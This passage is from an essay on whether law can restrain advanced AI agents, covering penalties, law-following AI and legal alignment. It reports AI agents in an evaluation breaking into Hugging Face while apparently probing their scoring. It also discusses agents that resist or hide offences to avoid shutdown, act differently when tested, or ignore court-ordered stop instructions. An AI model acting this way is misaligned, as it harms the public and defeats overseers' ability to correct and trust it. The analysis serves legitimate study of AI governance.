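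This is a good reason to doubt that societies would lose power without resisting, but it does not show that the resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and replied that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the laws and opinions that might restrain them. People can threaten to stop work while employers and governments still need them, but they may lose that leverage if they wait. It therefore matters far more that they resist early than that they resist at some point.

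### What to watch for

Some of these disagreements could be settled by evidence. The table sets out what each side should expect to see.

| Question | If people are losing their hold on the powerful | If they are keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Do employers need people? | The gap in young people's employment spreads to experienced staff | The gap closes, or other causes explain it |
| Do states need taxpayers? | Revenue shifts to AI companies, and public services and rights then decline | Services and rights survive the shift, as in Norway |
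| Do commanders need soldiers? | Orders succeed although many people refuse | Refusals still stop orders |
| Do the rich gain most from AI? | Owners with more computing power earn higher rates of return | Returns are similar for large and small owners |
| Can citizens organise? | Protests fail more often where governments use AI for surveillance | Protests succeed more often where citizens use AI |

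Drago and Laine propose the test about taxpayers. They think the intelligence curse will have taken hold when ordinary countries' accounts start to resemble those of oil states. In 2022 the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, raised 11.5 per cent of its revenue from corporate taxes, while Saudi Arabia got about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. Norway shows why the accounts are not enough. Researchers can use them to judge whether a government could ignore its citizens and still fund itself, but they would also have to check whether it had begun to ignore them.

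The test about soldiers matters most for law and is the hardest to carry out. Nobody can be sure whether an order would still be carried out despite a mass refusal until people refuse, and governments keep much about their military systems secret. Outsiders might still learn how many people must approve the use of a weapon, and whether one official can change the system's instructions alone. These facts could change years before tax revenue does, because a ruler can automate his guards while everyone else is still working and paying taxes.

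## Sanctions, comprehension and AI built to obey the law

The makers of automated guards could design them to refuse unlawful orders. If they did, a ruler could not use the guards against the courts, even if he no longer needed any human soldiers. People would then keep some of the protection they now get from being needed by the ruler, but they would not regain any equality of power.

Law usually works through officials who publish rules that people can follow and punish those who break them. This requires that officials can detect a breach and act on it, and that people can tell what the rules demand. Officials could lose that ability if AI systems became more capable than they are, and people could lose theirs if AI systems wrote the rules.

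### Three roles for AI

Kolt expects AI agents to take on three roles in the legal system. He illustrates the first two with a start-up whose founder uses AI agents instead of hiring staff. One agent collects market data from websites, another studies patents to design a product, and a third prepares a pitch for investors.

- Subject: the agents can do things that would be unlawful for a person, such as misleading investors with inflated forecasts.
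- User: an agent might buy data under a contract and want to sue a supplier who fails to deliver. It has no standing in court, but websites already exist through which AI agents can hire people to act for them.
- Maker and enforcer: in 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written, and some American federal judges have used AI to research and draft opinions. AI could also look for tax evasion or issue traffic fines from camera footage, and might eventually decide which laws to enforce and against whom.

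One system could hold several of these roles at once. An AI agent that helped write or enforce rules on cryptocurrency could treat its own transactions leniently. Kolt points out that several Claude models have already helped, at Anthropic's invitation, to write the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour.

He also warns of a "legal monoculture". Most agents will probably run on a handful of models, so the AI that drafts a statute and the AI that interprets it in court may share biases. A human judge who thinks differently from the legislators has a better chance of noticing their mistakes.

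### Why punishment may not deter

The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin defined legal duty by the threat of punishment. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes similarly advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about what the courts might do to him. To govern AI agents in this way, courts would need penalties that work on them. Kolt lists disabling an agent, barring it from certain activities, confiscating its assets, and altering or destroying it. He gives three reasons why these might fail:

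- Developers and users may not want to build in penalties that could cost them business.
- People may be unable to disable or destroy an agent more capable than they are.
- Even a penalty that people could impose might not deter an agent whose motives are unlike those of a person or a company.

The second reason is the problem Hart raised with his giants. The third applies to weak systems too. An AI agent that owns nothing and does not mind being shut down has nothing to lose. An agent that does mind being shut down can be deterred, but it also has a reason to hide its offences or, if it is strong enough, to resist. Salib and Goldstein expected this kind of resistance when an AI system has nothing to gain from obedience.

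Chesterman similarly argues that licences and liability, like punishments, depend on a state's ability to enforce them. A superintelligence might foresee and defeat any attempt to restrain it, or manipulate officials into giving way. The question would then be whether human law was still sovereign, meaning that its decisions were final, rather than whether it should recognise AI systems as persons.

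Chesterman writes that states could reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions, ban self-replicating machines, or let AI systems act on people's behalf but never in their own name. They could also agree on common standards through an international charter. All of these measures depend on governments that can still make AI developers comply, so they are ways to prevent a loss of sovereignty but would be of little use after one.

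For now, Chesterman would keep AI systems as property and hold their makers and users responsible. If an AI system were itself liable but owned nothing, its manufacturer could tell an injured person to claim damages from the system, which could not pay them. Letting AI systems own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, would give the injured person something to claim, but it would not help if no court could compel the system to pay.

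### Reaching AI through its owner

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an attack METR described in its August report. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

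California could sue OpenAI without proving that the agents intended anything or were legal persons. The company can pay a penalty and change how it builds and tests its systems, so a judgment against it could prevent later attacks. But the lawsuit came four months after the break-in. METR found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation, and a threat to the company's money would not obviously affect that goal.

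Suing owners also becomes less effective as AI systems get better at hiding what they do. Suppose safeguards cost a company 10 points and reduce the chance of an attack that does 100 points of damage from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If the company is certain to pay for any damage, the safeguards save it 15 points on average, so it buys them. If victims can trace only half of attacks to the company, the safeguards save it only 7.5 points, and it does better without them. The same is true if the company is worth only 50 points, because it cannot pay more than it has.

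An owner may also be unable to carry out a court's order. Suppose a judge orders him to stop his AI agent, and he tells it to stop. An agent designed to do what he really wants might carry on, because it can infer that he gave the instruction only under compulsion. He could then truthfully tell the judge that he had done what he could.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that the law will fail more completely than this. He calls conduct "a-legal" when it is neither legal nor illegal because the law's categories do not fit it. Companies that copy text from the internet to train their models say this is lawful and many writers disagree, but both sides accept that copyright law applies. Veitch thinks the decisions a trained system then makes for itself are different, because no legal person has made them and no punishment can influence them. He compares applying the law to such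 a system to reading a criminal statute to a horse.

Veitch does not expect dictatorships to do any better. Their police can imprison a dissident but not a program that can copy itself or move abroad. Dictatorships also rely on their followers' loyalty, which he thinks an AI agent can only simulate.

Veitch is right that some familiar punishments make no sense for software, but his comparison with a horse is poor because current AI systems can work out, with some reliability, what a statute forbids, and a horse cannot. Legislators can also adapt the law's categories. Recent laws on advanced AI in California and New York refer to AI conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In its lawsuit, California treats the harm autonomous agents did as a possible breach of duty by their maker.

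Harms that do not come from any particular wrongful act are harder to address. Kolt imagines billions of AI agents making rapid decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. He also quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined an AI system that knew every financial regulation and was told to seek "maximum profit legally". Schneier expected it to find new ways around the rules, some beyond human understanding. Prosecutors would have no crime to charge, and legislators might not know the loopholes existed.

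### Rules that people cannot follow or check

Kolt fears that if AI systems also made the law, it would lose several features that the rule of law requires. Suppose an AI system writes the food safety rules for a town's bakers. If it revises them every hour, a baker cannot know which version applied when she made the morning's bread, so the law is not stable. If no human can follow the system's reasoning, she cannot predict how a rule will apply to a new recipe. If the rules require her to test for ten thousand contaminants, she may understand them and still be unable to obey them. And if each bakery has its own unpublished rules that change from moment to moment, Kolt would call them arbitrary power rather than law.

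Kolt accepts that AI systems might also make the law more consistent. The baker could use an AI assistant to keep track of the rules and tell her what to do. But she would have to trust the assistant, and her neighbours could not help her check it if their rules were different.

Günther (2026) argues in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that individual rules of this kind would destroy solidarity. Each citizen would know only her own instructions, while the state would know everyone's, so nobody could put herself in another person's place. This would also weaken the coalitions that restrain a ruler. In Weingast's model, two groups can protect each other only if they agree on what counts as a violation. If an AI system uses private data to calculate a different tax for every farmer, no farmer can tell whether his neighbour is paying a fair share or being robbed.

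Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. This is a version of the equality thesis based on equality of understanding instead of force. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning from reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider the results of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its developer kept its workings secret. Disclosure would have solved that problem, but it would not help if a superintelligent judge's reasoning were beyond human understanding.

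Rost identifies another problem by comparing an AI authority with a central bank. Legislators may not know exactly how a central bank reached a decision, but they can question its leaders, see whether inflation met the target, and appoint new leaders. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. An AI authority far more capable than the legislators could defeat all of them at once, because the legislators could not follow its reasons, judge its answers, or be sure of removing it. It might also influence the statistics they used to measure its success.

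Rost considers only a single AI authority, and he accepts that several systems with different aims might be able to check one another. He also suggests limiting such an authority to areas where people can judge the results. For example, someone who cannot follow a chess program's reasoning can still see that it has won. Court judgments are harder to assess this way, because people often disagree about whether a judgment was right long after they know its effects.

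### Enforcement without gaps

Enforcing law too thoroughly can also harm it. Police and inspectors now miss most minor offences, but Kolt expects AI systems to make it possible to detect and punish nearly all of them. Suppose a town fines people 100 points for bad parking and catches one offender in twenty, so the average penalty is 5 points per offence. If cameras catch every offender, the average rises to 100 points, and the law becomes twenty times as harsh although the fine hasn't changed.

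Legislators could reduce the fine, but the damage is harder to repair if the law itself is unjust. People have often opposed such laws by breaking them openly, and Kolt fears that AI enforcement would end this. Someone who wanted to challenge a law in court might also suffer the penalty before a judge heard the argument.

Günther is concerned about devices that make it impossible to break a rule. A driver can still take a speed bump too fast if he is willing to damage his car, but he cannot override a chip that controls his speed. Günther accepts that it would be hard to object to a chip that prevents drunk driving. But he worries that people would lose the ability to judge whether a rule deserves obedience if devices did most of their obeying for them.

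Gaps in enforcement also give weak people some power. Jurors in eighteenth-century England could refuse to convict a poacher, and their rulers had to take this into account. A government whose AI systems detected, judged and punished offences would not need jurors. It might still be unable to punish a powerful AI system or the company that owned it. Ordinary people would then live under perfectly enforced rules that did not bind the strong, contrary to the rule of law.

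### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building obedience to the law into AI agents instead of relying on punishment. A law-following AI serves its user but refuses to break the law for them. The paper contrasts it with "AI henchmen", which are equally loyal but will break the law whenever this helps their user and they expect to get away with it. A henchman may behave well most of the time, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid attracting the police, so a good record is weak evidence that an agent is law-following.

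O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado 2025) compares this status with that of certain entities in Spanish law that have no legal personality. But an agent without property cannot pay a fine, so whether it obeys the law depends almost entirely on how its makers design it.

The proposal has precedents in how the law treats other artificial bodies. American states charter corporations only for lawful purposes. Directors who deliberately make a corporation break the law violate their duty to it, and courts can dissolve a corporation that keeps offending. In government, soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the law already requires corporations and governments to be law-abiding by design and should require the same of AI agents.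 But the precedents are weaker than they look, because corporations and governments act through people, whom courts can dismiss, fine or imprison.

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to obey mainly the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules on injuring others, not every minor regulation. They think the case is strongest where AI agents replace government officials, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. A government might have to show that an agent would follow the law before using it in such a role. In other roles, fines and damages might be enough to discourage people from using agents that would break the law for them.

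Such agents would make it harder for a few people who commanded AI to seize a state. An unlawful order to arrest the judges would fail even if no human officers remained to refuse it. But a ruler who controlled the legislature could make the arrests lawful first. In Hart's imagined kingdom, where everything Rex I enacts is law, law-following AI would carry out whatever he enacted. As a real example of what law can permit, Veitch notes that English law allowed a husband to rape his wife until the 1990s. Requiring the agents to obey constitutional law as well helps only where the constitution forbids such abuses and is hard for rulers to change.

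### Which law, and who interprets it

Law-following AI is part of a wider field of research called legal alignment, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) defines as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. The field has three branches: training systems to comply with the content of the law, borrowing judges' methods of interpretation for cases the rules do not settle, and using legal concepts as models for making AI systems reliable and cooperative. The paper calls the result a "lower bound", because an AI system can do a great deal of harm without breaking any law.

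They prefer law to other standards mainly because, in a democracy, elected legislators make it in public and citizens can campaign to change it. AI companies, by contrast, now write most of the principles their systems follow, with little public involvement.

Some laws need adapting before an AI agent can follow them. Fraud, for instance, usually requires the offender to know that a statement is false, and it is unclear what an AI system knows in this sense. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could follow a rule against making false or misleading statements to obtain someone's property. A court could then judge the agent's conduct without having to determine its state of mind.

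It is harder to decide whose law the agent should follow. Suppose a woman in Canada asks an American company's AI system, running on servers in Ireland, to publish an accusation against a man in Singapore. The accusation might be lawful in one country and libellous in another. Kolt and colleagues list the location of the system, its servers, its developer, its user and the people affected as possible tests. The agent also needs a way to interpret unclear rules, either by their wording or by their purpose. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make these choices.

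The agent must also decide how much legal risk to take. Suppose it refuses any order it thinks has at least a 5 per cent chance of being unlawful. If its estimates are accurate, it will refuse nineteen lawful orders for every unlawful one among those at exactly 5 per cent. A higher threshold would make the agent more useful, but it would also obey more unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to allowing some risk, and think agents could consult lawyers in hard cases.

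Whoever sets that threshold and chooses the method of interpretation will decide millions of cases that never reach a judge. Human courts could keep final authority if agents had to accept their rulings, even mistaken ones. But the agents would then serve anyone who filled the courts with loyal judges. Letting agents decide for themselves whether a court is legitimate could prevent this, but it would take final authority away from humans. Anthropic's constitution, which asks Claude to judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, accepts some loss of human authority to reduce the risk of AI serving whoever captures the courts.

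Research on these problems is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming they reached a consensus.

### Whether trained respect for law holds

None of this will protect anyone unless training works in situations the trainers did not foresee. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that some kinds of training carry over surprisingly well. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the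 models' scores on it but did not improve their behaviour in separate audits.

These results suggest that AI systems learn good conduct better from reasons and examples than from practising for a test, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to train one to take Hart's internal point of view. But the experiments concerned ethics, not law, and used models much less capable than those a court would need to worry about.

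Later evidence from the same company is less hopeful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), written by Jack Lindsey for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of AI models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, because one kind of training can work much better than the rest and still not be dependable. Dependable behaviour matters most to the law in rare emergencies such as a coup, which are hard to reproduce in training.

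Hernandez Delgado also doubts that training can make obedience to the law last. Tests may not show whether an agent will keep obeying. Kolt reports that researchers can measure whether AI agents commit fraud, insider trading or breaches of copyright, and that telling an agent to comply with the law sometimes improves its behaviour. But agents often recognise when they are being tested and act differently. A more capable agent might also break the law only in ways that people cannot detect. A clever henchman would therefore pass the same tests as a law-following agent. Kolt suggests using AI systems to check other AI systems, which helps only if people have an independent reason to trust the checkers.

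Human societies manage with imperfect obedience. If AI agents broke the law once in every 100,000 tasks and performed ten million tasks a day, there would be 100 offences a day, which courts could handle much as they handle human crime. Hart explained that a legal system can tolerate offenders because none of them is as strong as everyone else combined. If an AI system commanded an army, or was far more capable than its overseers, a single failure might be enough to put it beyond the law's control. Training AI to obey the law therefore has to be more reliable the more powerful the AI is relative to those who enforce it.

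### Protection that depends on the designers

A deeper objection would remain even if training were perfectly reliable. If an AI system respects people's rights only because a company trained it to, people keep those rights by the company's permission, since the company can retrain it. Hume's helpless creatures likewise kept their possessions only by permission and had to rely on their masters' humanity. The AI system also gains nothing from the arrangement and would not be harmed if it ended, so the arrangement looks much more like kindness than justice in Hume's sense.

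One reply is that people also have to learn respect for law. Günther notes how much effort adults put into teaching small children not to run across the road at a red light. Nietzsche thought that parents had taught their children to admire just acts for so long that everyone had forgotten the bargain behind them. Chesterman similarly says that one approach to AI safety treats law as a "species of moral education". It would be odd to dismiss an AI system's respect for law merely because it came from training, since nobody dismisses a judge's integrity because she learned it from her parents.

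The reply is partly right, but human upbringing has features that AI training lacks. Millions of parents and teachers bring up children independently, and none of them can rewrite an adult's character. A handful of companies train the leading AI systems, and each can change every copy of its systems. People who have learned to respect the law also keep living among others who will resent them for breaking it.

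Ancient Rome shows how much this last difference matters. In an emergency, the Romans could give one man a dictator's powers for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. Rost points out that he lived in a community that expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused. The Romans therefore did not have to rely on his upbringing alone, however good it may have been.

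Governments could respond to the concentration of training in a few companies by regulating how those companies train AI. Kolt quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a law could require every AI system's constitution to begin with a "special section that takes precedence". Kolt suggests that this section could require AI systems to obey the law. Claude's constitution does not include obeying the law among its absolute rules. Independent inspectors could check the training, and companies might need permission to change the section.

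People would then have more than the designers' kindness to rely on. They could sue a company that weakened the protections, or vote for a government that would punish it. In Hume's terms, they would have a relationship of justice with the designers but not with the AI systems, because the designers are still vulnerable to them. Sugden's workers protected their sick colleagues in a similar way, because each able worker knew the others could punish him for not contributing.

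But this protection lasts only while people can compel the designers and the designers can control what they build. AI systems already write much of the code for their successors and have helped to write the principles that guide them. Kolt warns that using law to restrain AI becomes circular once AI systems write both the law and the code. AI systems trained to respect the law could continue to do so after humans no longer match them in power. If people discovered a flaw in that training only then, they could ask the systems to accept a correction but could not force them to.
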